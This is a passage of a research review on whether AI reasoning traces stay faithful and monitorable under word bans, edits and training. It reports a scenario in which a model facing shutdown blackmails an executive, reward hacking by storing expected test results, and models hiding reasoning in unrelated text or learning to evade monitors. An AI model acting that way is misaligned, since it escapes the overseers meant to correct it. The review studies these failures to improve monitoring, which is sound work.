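| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Restricting the reasoning to Latin letters raised all three models' accuracy on puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, presumably because the models then reasoned mostly in English. Restricting it to Chinese characters helped less reliably, and lowered the accuracy of two of the three models on Japanese puzzles. Accuracy on English and French puzzles fell sharply when the models had to reason in Chinese characters, and accuracy on Chinese puzzles fell when they had to reason in Latin letters.

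Wang, Lange and colleagues also converted the activity of each layer in the models into the token it made most likely. On Hindi puzzles, these tokens were in Latin script for most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model and in Hindi script only for the last few. Restricting the model to Latin letters brought its written trace closer to its internal processing.

These figures may not generalize far. Without a mask, the 70-billion-parameter model never reached an answer on about a quarter of the Hindi puzzles, so some of its gain could come from finishing more traces rather than reasoning better. Some of the results behind the averages are also odd. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 35% of the Arabic puzzles without a mask and 49% in Latin letters, but 81% when it could use Arabic and Chinese characters together. Stronger models may have little to gain. The full DeepSeek-R1, from which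 the three smaller models learned, solved at least 81% of the puzzles at every level of difficulty in all six languages without a mask.

### What separates a harmless veto from a harmful one

A constraint can also require words instead of forbidding them. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step" while the models' separate thinking mode was turned off. On school mathematics, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +2.5 points across seven models. On the 2026 AIME problems, three of four models gained 1 to 2.5 points, less than the typical variation between runs. The accuracy of the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

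The effects were mostly small, which is unsurprising. The prompts already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the forced words added almost nothing, and the models could continue in nearly any way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about constraints that reach further into a trace. Even so, one model lost more than 6 points after being made to open with a harmless-looking phrase, so researchers can't always predict a constraint's effect from its wording.

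Two conditions explain most of the other results. Banning words or languages should do little harm if the model can express the same reasoning step in other words and reasons well in the text it is still allowed to use. Qwen3-32B met both conditions when "wait" was banned and it wrote "hold on" instead. When reasoning about English knights-and-knaves puzzles was restricted to Chinese characters, the model could still express every step, but it did not reason well in Chinese.

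Whether two wordings are equivalent depends on the model as well as the language. The distilled models scored only 5% on these puzzles in Hindi script, though a person who speaks Hindi can solve them that way. The ban reduced the small Qwen3 models' performance far more than Qwen3-32B's, although all of them could still use "hold on". In Nguyen and colleagues' film-review test, replacing even a one-word answer with near-synonyms lowered scores by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

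We can't tell from the allowed mass whether the second condition holds. A mask that permits only Latin letters may well remove most of the probability when a model starts reasoning about a Hindi puzzle, yet that mask raised accuracy by 24 points.

Training can achieve what a veto aims for while also making the model better at what remains. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, trained two distilled models to reflect less by giving each solution this reward:

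reward = correctness × (1 − penalty for reflection words − penalty for length)

Correctness is scored 1 or 0, and both penalties compare a solution with the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. Even a short wrong answer gets no reward, so the model gains nothing by dropping a check it needed. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 35% shorter, and its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.7 points. The same model lost 8 to 9 points on AIME when NoWait banned the words outright, so much of that loss probably came from the sudden ban and not from reflecting less.

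Yu and colleagues also observe that wrong answers contain more reflection words than right ones, and conclude that too much reflection leads to errors. This observation is weaker evidence for their view than the training result, because hard problems would produce both more reflection and more mistakes.

Something similar may be possible for languages. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the user's question. They combined a large amount of English reasoning with ordinary multilingual instructions and translated traces in 44 languages, with at most 5,000 traces for most languages. The model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some for which it had seen no translated traces, and the researchers report that its performance stayed strong.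 The 5% score for reasoning in Hindi script is therefore better evidence of how developers trained those distilled models than of any limit on reasoning in Hindi.

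## Whether the answer still depends on an altered reasoning trace

A model that keeps its accuracy when "wait" is banned may still rely on its reasoning trace, or it may reach the answer without using the trace. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses "causal faithfulness" for a stricter form of faithfulness, in which the answer must also depend on the text of the trace. Researchers test for this by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

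### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes four such tests, which Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. The tester cuts the trace short and asks for the answer immediately, replaces the trace with dots, inserts a mistake and lets the model continue, or rewords the trace. In the first three tests, an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. In the fourth, the meaning stays the same, so a changed answer suggests that the model relied on something other than the stated reasoning.

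Suppose a trace contains the correct step 12 × 3 = 36, and a tester changes the result to 46. If the model still gives the right final answer, it may have produced it without using the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the error.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate these cases by hand. They changed a number in correct solutions to school word problems and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all older models now, continue from there. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. All three models recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. In GPT-4, larger errors led to more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones. In the other two models, most of the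 increase was in unfaithful recoveries. A test that only counts unchanged answers would not detect this difference.

A silent correction doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number had already appeared in the question or in earlier reasoning, so it may have taken the number from there.

A model may also be able to redo whatever the tester removes. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by its "advantage":

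advantage = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance just before it

They estimate each chance by having the model finish the text 50 times. In one geometry problem, a self-check that uncovered a sign error raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier self-check with similar wording made no difference. They also describe a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate correctly from any point in its trace. Working out part of the expression is necessary for the answer, but the step has no advantage because the model would have reached the answer anyway.

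### Seven edits to nine models' traces

The largest test of recovery is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces from nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They made each of seven kinds of edit at five points in every trace, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and deleted everything after the edit. The model that wrote the trace then continued each edited version eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations in total.

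The table shows how much each edit lengthened or shortened the traces. The medians are across the nine models, and the lengths exclude the inserted text.

| Edit | Median change in length | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +6% | 0% to +404% |
| Paraphrase the whole trace so far | −37% | −62% to +331% |
| Scatter random characters through the last step | +18% | +6% to +502% |
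| Replace the last step with text from Wikipedia | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| Insert a false mathematical fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
| Replace the last step with the start of an unrelated trace | +35% | +21% to +441% |

Most models recovered from nearly every edit, reaching the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on almost all problems. Earlier edits did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

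Recovery could take many extra tokens. Wikipedia text lengthened traces by more than 200% on average, wherever it appeared. But two models account for much of that average. One of them, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even after a harmless correct step, so recovering from bad text can't explain all of its extra length.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although it was meant to preserve the reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrased text expressing less doubt. About 15% of sentences in the original traces expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text and about 8% in what the models wrote next. After the other edits, the models expressed doubt much more often, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

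The paraphrases weren't perfect, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. A judge model rated 92% to 98% of a sample equivalent to the originals, depending on the subject, so some had lost or changed a step. An experiment by von Recum and colleagues gives better evidence that doubt helps. On the logic problems, they added "Wait" straight after each edit. After an unrelated opening, this raised the models' recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points. The gain was at most 3 points after a paraphrase and less than 1 after a wrong step.

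Every model had already solved all the problems. This makes it easier to attribute failures to the edits, but it also makes recovery more likely, because a model that can solve a problem easily can start again after an edit. Du and colleagues found that responses to easy mathematics problems often contained no step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer, while responses to hard competition problems nearly always contained at least one. The NoWait ban likewise hurt distilled models mainly on hard problems. Also, a model that solved a problem once may fail on a second attempt even without an edit, so the smallest model's results may exaggerate the damage.

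These experiments measure whether a model can recover from an edit, not whether its answer depends on the trace. After each edit, the model could redo the work in the rest of its trace, and its answer might depend entirely on that new text. In another experiment, von Recum and colleagues edited traces 30% of the way through and had a different model finish them. On these problems, recovery depended far more on which model finished the trace than on which one started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of the problems when it continued traces by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered on only 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, and on 65% when it continued its own.

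### Do models notice the changes?

If a model detects an edit to its reasoning trace, it may respond as if it were being tested. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four large open-weight models could detect such edits: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The study used science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and edited half of the traces by inserting, deleting, paraphrasing or replacing text.

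When the researchers warned the models that their traces might have been edited, the models' accuracy at telling edited traces from intact ones was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant. Without a warning, accuracy was no better than chance. The models often failed to notice even when the second half of a trace had been deleted. They were about as good at spotting edits to other models' traces as to their own, which suggests that they were looking for odd reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of their own reasoning.

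Locating the edit was even harder unless it was conspicuous. On the general-knowledge questions, the researchers told the models the type of edit and asked which step it affected. The models located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time.

This is compatible with von Recum and colleagues' results, in which models often rejected inserted text without being warned, because a model can reject a passage without suspecting that someone else wrote it. One model, given the start of an unrelated trace, wrote, "I think I went a bit off track there", and returned to the problem. It treated the inserted text as its own digression.

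A model's internal activity can also differ after an edit that its output doesn't mention. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity at the end of each trace, and these distinguished paraphrased traces from originals with up to 99.6% accuracy. The two studies used different models, and a classifier can detect a difference that the model doesn't use. Here, though, the models continued in the paraphrase's more confident style, so the change affected what they wrote next.

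For the models that Napa and colleagues tested, the results reduce the worry that suspicion distorts tests of faithfulness. The researchers could not test the leading proprietary models because the providers don't let users supply the beginning of a trace.

### Text the model could have written itself

Models may also respond weakly to an edit because it doesn't fit the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an intervention "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and "off-policy" if not. Sentences written by a person, or by the same model in a different context, are usually off-policy.

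The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy insertions in a fictional scenario where a company is about to shut a model down, and the model learns from emails that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some traces, the model decides to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested another approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or the same model's other traces. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at the point of insertion and used those with the intended meaning.

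Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, whereas on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The immediate reactions differed less, with the model changing its plan after 62% to 65% of off-policy insertions and 67% of on-policy ones, but it ignored the off-policy sentences about twice as often. Researchers who test with handwritten edits could therefore conclude that an answer barely depends on the trace when the model simply ignored text that didn't fit.

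Resampling can also help show whether an answer survives a deletion because the model restored the missing idea or because the answer didn't depend on it. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence once and let the model continue, the same idea often came back later, and all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out, and then checked whether the decision had changed. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

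Another experiment used traces that had ended in a wrong answer suggested by a hint, which the traces never mentioned. The same model then received parts of each trace with the same question but no hint. The more of the trace the model received, the more likely it was to choose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices in the traces. For example, the model wrote "wait" 30% less often with a hint. These answers clearly depended on the trace, but a reader of the trace would not have learned that the hint had led to them.

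### Tracing where the information goes

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general definition that doesn't depend on a particular kind of edit. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the trace, or it can bypass the trace and reach the answer directly. They consider a trace faithful if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | Formal version |
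|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Someone who knows the trace can predict the answer | H(A given C) is low |
| Completeness | Once the trace is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer | I(P; A given C) is close to 0 |
| Necessity | Changing the trace changes the answer | A depends causally on C |

P is the prompt, C is the trace and A is the answer. H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A trace can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a model might choose an answer directly from the prompt and then write an argument for it. The trace would be sufficient because it points to the answer, but not necessary because the model would give the same answer without it.

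Jia and colleagues estimate completeness and necessity by blocking the answer's access to either the prompt or the trace inside the model and measuring how far the answer's probabilities shift. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part. They checked these measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so the measures should have rated Qwen as more faithful. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity did, but blocking access to the trace made the DeepSeek model look more dependent on it. With only two models, a random ranking would be right half the time, so the result is weak support even for the measures that ranked them correctly.

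The hint experiment by Macar and colleagues shows a gap in the definition. If a hint biases each step and the steps determine the answer, all the information passes through the trace, and the trace can meet all three conditions without mentioning the hint. Information flow therefore explains whether the answer depends on the trace better than it explains whether the trace includes what influenced it.

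Under this definition, a word ban could make a trace less faithful. If the ban prevents a model from writing down a fact from the prompt, the model may still use that fact when it answers, so the answer could stay correct while the trace becomes less complete.

Jia and colleagues also changed training so that it strengthened the route through the trace more than the direct route. In a code-repair task, the models still learned to cheat by storing the expected test results in a table. With three of the four training changes, their traces revealed the cheating far more often than after ordinary training.

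### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Tests of faithfulness are hard to validate because nobody can directly observe the true reason for a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava got around this with two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. They led one version to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and the other London. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is" is a faithful explanation only for the first. For that version, a good test would score "because Berlin is" higher than "because London is". All seven tests they tried, including the four by Lanham and colleagues, often did no better than chance.

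The main experiments used explanations that the researchers had constructed. A model may respond weakly to text it would not have written, which could partly explain the low scores. *CASE* (2026) views the same work more favourably and adopts two of the tests (cutting the trace short and replacing it with filler) because they ranked among the most reliable. This is compatible with the original finding, since even the highest-ranked tests could be poor.

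Another approach, used in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), is to compare test results with human annotators' labels of traces as faithful or unfaithful. Agreement was measured on a set of algebra problems, with 0 meaning chance and 100 meaning perfect agreement. The test that inserts mistakes scored 54 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 11 for Qwen2.5-7B. The test that removes steps scored 28 for Llama and −3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A test that works for one model may therefore be nearly useless for another.

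Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found a test in the same data that pointed the wrong way. It removes each step in turn and averages the effect on the probability of the final answer:

score = average of |probability with the whole trace − probability without the step|

A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace, but in pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the faithful one scored higher only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Faithful traces with correct answers had the lowest average score, 0.23, compared with 0.41 for unfaithful traces with correct answers.

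Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so removing it changes little. If a model has instead built an argument around an answer it couldn't have reached on its own, the answer may depend heavily on every step of that argument. Fragile reasoning would then score better on the test. The test did no better than chance among traces with wrong answers.

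Human labels are an imperfect standard too, since annotators can't see what happened inside the model. They may also have been influenced by whether the answer was right, as 69% of the traces they labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. To avoid relying on annotators, the researchers collected cases in which a model switched from a wrong answer to the right one after a hint it didn't acknowledge. The test again rated the unfaithful traces as more faithful than the comparison traces. But the comparison traces came from problems the models had solved unaided, where they could easily replace a missing step, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The test may still be a reasonable measure of how much an answer depends on the trace, but that dependence doesn't show that the trace accurately reports where the answer came from.

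### From edited traces to masked ones

Editing a reasoning trace inserts text the model didn't generate, whereas a masked model still generates every token from those the mask allows. Whether masked text counts as on-policy depends on how much probability the mask removes. If the mask keeps 99% of the probability at each step, the unmasked model would produce a 20-token sentence with no forbidden tokens about 82% of the time, so most sentences written under the mask are ones the model could plausibly have written without it. If the mask forces a token with a probability of 0.001, the result is more like a handwritten insertion.

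A light mask could influence the answer more than experiments with foreign text suggest, because nothing in the trace looks out of place. The closest comparison may be the unmentioned hint, which changed the answer through many small choices, each plausible enough that the model did not immediately correct it. However, a hint always pushes towards the same answer, while a ban on a few words usually favours no particular answer, so the ban's effects may largely cancel out.

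Findings about recovery carry over less well, because in von Recum and colleagues' main experiments the interference stopped after one edit and the model could then continue freely. They came closer to continuous interference when they inserted up to five wrong steps into logic traces, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between insertions. The table shows accuracy for QwQ-32B and four distilled Qwen models.

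| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 63.4% | 45.6% |

The damage accumulated in the distilled models, even though each had a paragraph without interference in which to recover from every mistake. A mask allows no such break and may block the words a model would use to correct itself. But most masks don't insert false statements, so each intervention should usually do less harm.

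Paraphrasing is a closer parallel to a ban on words of doubt, because both remove hesitation throughout a passage without adding false claims. But the model could still write "wait" after a paraphrase, though it mostly did not. The paraphrase may have done more harm than NoWait because it gave the model a confident style to imitate, while the ban removed particular words without removing the tendency to doubt.

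Resampling is a more direct way to test a masked trace. A researcher could remove an idea from the trace, resample with the same mask until the idea stayed out, and measure how much the answer changed. Repeating this on unmasked traces for the same problems would show whether the mask had made the answer more or less dependent on the trace. The mask would have to stay on during resampling, or the model could use the forbidden words to repair the trace. The problems would also have to be hard enough that the model couldn't solve them again from the beginning.

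## Whether a monitor can still read a constrained reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can determine the answer and still be of little use for oversight, as were the traces in Macar and colleagues' experiment that never mentioned the hint behind them. A mask might make this worse by removing words that a monitor relies on, or the model might give the same evidence in other words. Finding out which happens requires a way to score the monitor's performance.

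### How researchers score monitorability

The standard tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues (2025). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, groups the tests into three types:

| Type | What the monitor tries to detect | Example |
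|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the answer | A hint that favours one option |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorems it used in a physics problem |
| Outcome | A property of what the model did | Cheating on a coding task |

Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model chooses option C in 20% of its runs without a hint and in 80% of its runs with a hint that favours C. Of every 100 runs with the hint, 80 end in C, and the hint must account for at least 60 of those. The minimum share that the hint caused, R, is therefore 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75:

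R = (rate with the hint − rate without it) ÷ rate with the hint

If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 48 of the 80 traces, its raw detection rate is 0.6. Guan and colleagues divide this by R, which gives 0.8, and cap the result at 1. To penalize false alarms, they then multiply by √(a × b), where a and b are the shares of runs that the monitor correctly clears, a among hinted runs that don't end in C and b among runs without a hint. If a and b are both 90%, the final score is 0.72.

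*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the 0.8 is only an upper limit on the monitor's detection rate for answers that the hint caused. The rate is that high only if all 48 detections fell among the 60 answers that needed the hint. If the monitor also flagged all 20 runs that would have ended in C anyway, only 28 detections fell among the 60, which gives a lower limit of about 0.47. The two limits are equal if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. Otherwise, a gap can remain however many traces the researchers collect.

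The gap can change the conclusion of an experiment. After further training, a small Qwen model's score on logic problems with planted answers rose by 12.5 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper limit and fell by 6.2 points when they used the lower one.

None of these scores requires the trace to be faithful. A trace can misstate where an answer came from and still contain the evidence a monitor needs, as in METR's case of the invented dream. A trace that is accurate in nearly every detail can fail the test because it omits the one fact the monitor needs.

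### Influences that leave no mention in the trace

One hopeful view is that monitoring works whenever a model needs its trace to reach the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that earlier failures came from tasks the model could do without a trace. The trace could then be a justification for an answer the model had already computed. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, report failures that this explanation doesn't cover. They distinguish four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before:

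| Level | What the model needs the trace for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Using the factor that the monitor is looking for |
| 3 | Using that factor, over an unbroken run of tokens devoted mainly to it |

In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to choose one of ten thyroid diagnoses based on 22 facts about each patient. The researchers deleted one fact at a time, generated at least a thousand traces for each version, and compared how often the model was right. The level 1 test included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace.

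The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. Both figures were calculated in the same way as R. Yet the reasoning in the traces almost never used either fact. Models often restate all the patient's details at the start of a trace, so the researchers did not count a mention alone as use.

They also checked whether these influences had bypassed the trace. They took traces that the model had written without the fact, stopped each one where the answer had settled, added the fact, and asked for an immediate answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the trace, presumably by biasing many steps slightly, with no single step that a monitor could identify.

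The models had at most 31 billion parameters and the tasks were harmless, so the results may not carry over to deliberate misbehaviour by a leading model. The score also ignores false alarms, so a model could score perfectly by calling every fact an influence. That flaw could hide failures but would not create them. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the run of tokens is long enough. Monitors did well in the experiments by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, which were probably at that level.

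### Asking models to control their own traces

A monitor is also less reliable if the model can control what its trace contains. CoT-Control measures this ability with 14,076 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome", writing only in lowercase, or adding a given word to every sentence.

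OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports CoT-Control tests of 13 reasoning models. None of the frontier models current at the time followed instructions about how to write their reasoning in more than 15.4% of their traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its trace, compared with 61.9% in its final output. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised compliance by at most 4 percentage points.

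OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't avoid a word on request may also be unable to hide its reasoning from a monitor. But these instructions only loosely test the ability to hide reasoning. A trace written in lowercase is as easy to monitor as any other, and a model could mislead a monitor without changing its style.

CoT-Control also uses instructions rather than masks. A mask can keep "chromosome" out of a trace even if the model would have ignored a request to avoid the word. Low controllability is therefore evidence about the model's ability to shape its own trace, but it does not stop the surrounding software from changing that trace.

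### GPT-6 Astra

This reassurance was short-lived because newer models obeyed such instructions more often. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it compared traces of similar length because longer traces are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

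One instruction was to think about anything except the question. Asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", Astra filled its trace with text about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A monitor could learn nothing from that trace. But the question mainly tests recall, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when it needs that reasoning for a task.

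Astra also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on monitorability tests at most trace lengths. Its traces were often shorter, sometimes empty, and left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. The gap narrowed in longer traces, though not in every test. In one test, a patient's opinion about a health question shifted Astra's answers, while the trace gave an apparently independent reason for them.

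Higher controllability may not have caused this decline. Astra can also do far more without a trace than earlier models could, and OpenAI found that this ability and controllability had risen together. A model that needs fewer written steps gives a monitor less to read, even if it does nothing to control its trace.

OpenAI does not yet know why Astra's controllability rose. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the trace in training, but the ability grew during reinforcement learning. By contrast, the small OLMo model's score in the March study fell to less than a tenth of its starting value. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, OpenAI researchers found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase controllability. They expect traces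 to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, although they consider controllability and the ability to solve problems without a trace imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Some models may already have more control over their reasoning traces than they show. METR (2026) reports that controllability rose by an average of 5.9% after a small amount of further training, which METR considers too little to have taught the models a new skill. METR did not test whether monitors did worse after this training.

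### Training that weakens or restores the evidence

Training against forbidden strings can teach a model to express the same reasoning in other words. Training pressure on the trace can also remove evidence altogether. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small run with such pressure, which was not part of any production model. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without visibility of the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

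A mask doesn't change the model's parameters, so its direct effect ends when the developer turns it off. The effect could become permanent if the developer trained another model on the masked traces.

Training can also make traces more useful to monitors. Fu and colleagues tried three methods:

- The model imitated traces by a copy of itself that had received private guidance to describe how it used or rejected each hint.
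- The model earned rewards in reinforcement learning based on other models' judgements of its traces and answers.
- The model wrote its own traces and learned from the guided copy's feedback on them.

All three generally raised scores calculated with either limit. Fu and colleagues caution that a higher score alone doesn't prove that the monitor detects more of the answers a hint caused.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward traces that are informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor in training. This improved monitorability in three models with degraded traces. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Fu and colleagues object that this kind of reward can also favour information unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect. Still, the result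 for compressed reasoning suggests that training can recover some of the evidence a shorter trace loses.

### One veto at the start of a trace

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, come closest to testing a masked trace. They asked why many models score so low on controllability and found that part of the problem is how the trace opens. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B began nearly every trace with the same stock word. An instruction about the trace made suitable openings more likely, but the stock word still had more than 98% of the probability.

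The researchers vetoed the two most common openings at the first position and then let the models write without restriction. With instructions present, those openings held nearly all the probability, leaving an allowed mass of about 0.002. The veto raised average compliance over the whole trace, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo.

Most of OLMo's gain came from instructions to restyle the text, such as writing in Spanish or in capitals. Instructions to suppress content had less consistent results. Qwen avoided first-person words in 47% of its traces, up from 14%, while OLMo omitted a specified word in 2%, down from 6%.

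The change persisted long after the veto, much as one token at a fork can redirect an answer. This persistence is also a reason to trust low controllability scores less. Several of the tests require an unusual opening, but a model could begin a trace in its usual way and still deliberately leave something out halfway through. The tests may therefore underestimate the control that matters for monitoring.

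In a separate experiment without banned tokens, Van Deventer and colleagues compared controllability with monitorability across twelve models. The table gives rank correlations for two of their six tests of monitorability. A positive number means models better at following the instruction also tended to be easier to monitor.

| What the monitor had to detect | Adding or restyling content | Omitting a word | Avoiding first-person words |
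|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems used in physics problems | +0.29 to +0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Influence of a hint on science questions | +0.01 to +0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

The ability to suppress content sometimes correlated with lower monitorability, while the ability to add or restyle content mostly correlated with higher monitorability. Of the other four tests, two showed mostly weak correlations, one showed mixed results, and one, on moral judgements, showed only positive correlations, including for suppression.

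These correlations don't show that a model becomes harder to monitor when it learns to omit words. With only twelve models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.59 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the negative correlations in the table is that strong. The physics scores also ranged only from 0.87 to 0.96, so small measurement errors could change the models' ranking.

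The division between suppressing and adding content also doesn't always predict what happens in training. Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, in which models trained on documents about monitoring began to obscure their reasoning. The ability to start each sentence with a set marker predicted this, even though it counts as adding content, while the ability to change letter case did not.

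### Reading a masked trace

None of these experiments scored a monitor on traces written under a mask. Van Deventer and colleagues came close, but they did not run their monitors on the traces with vetoed openings. Any conclusion about masks is inferred from related evidence.

A mask that changes only the style of a trace should do little harm to monitoring, as long as the model still writes the same steps and the monitor can read them. Requiring a particular language could even help a monitor that reads that language better. Banning a few words should also matter little if the model has good substitutes and the monitor reads for meaning. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote "hold on" instead of "wait". A monitor that searches for particular words would fail much more easily.

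Shorter traces are a more likely problem for monitors. OpenAI found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and NoWait's ban on words of doubt shortened the output of the larger mathematics models by 13% to 31%. A monitor might lose nothing if the missing text only rechecked a finished answer. But a passage expressing doubt may be the only place where a model mentions that it is relying on a hint or that a shortcut breaks the rules.

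The effect of banning a fact or topic should depend on how much the model needs to write about it. At Bürger and colleagues' level 3, the model has to write a long run of tokens about it. Under a ban, the model would have to find other words, which a monitor might still understand, or lose the ability to use the fact or topic, which might lower its accuracy. If the model can use the fact or topic without writing about it, the ban could remove the only mention and leave the answer unchanged, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see no sign of a problem.

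The mask's influence may be just as hard to find in the trace. If it biases many small choices, as the patient's sex apparently did in the thyroid diagnoses, a monitor reading one trace will probably miss it. A developer has a better chance of detecting it, because they can run the same prompts many times with and without the mask.

Such a comparison would need both of Fu and colleagues' limits, because a mask can change how often the hint works. In the earlier example, the hint raised the rate of answer C from 20% to 80%, and the monitor flagged 60% of the hinted C answers. Suppose a mask makes the model less responsive to the hint, so that C rises only to 40%, while the monitor still flags 60%:

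| | R | Upper limit on detection | Lower limit on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.75 | 80% | 47% |
| Mask | 0.50 | 100% | 20% |

The standard score uses the upper limit, which would suggest that the mask had made detection perfect, even though the monitor flagged the same share of traces. The lower limit would suggest that detection had become much worse. The data would not be enough to tell which was true.

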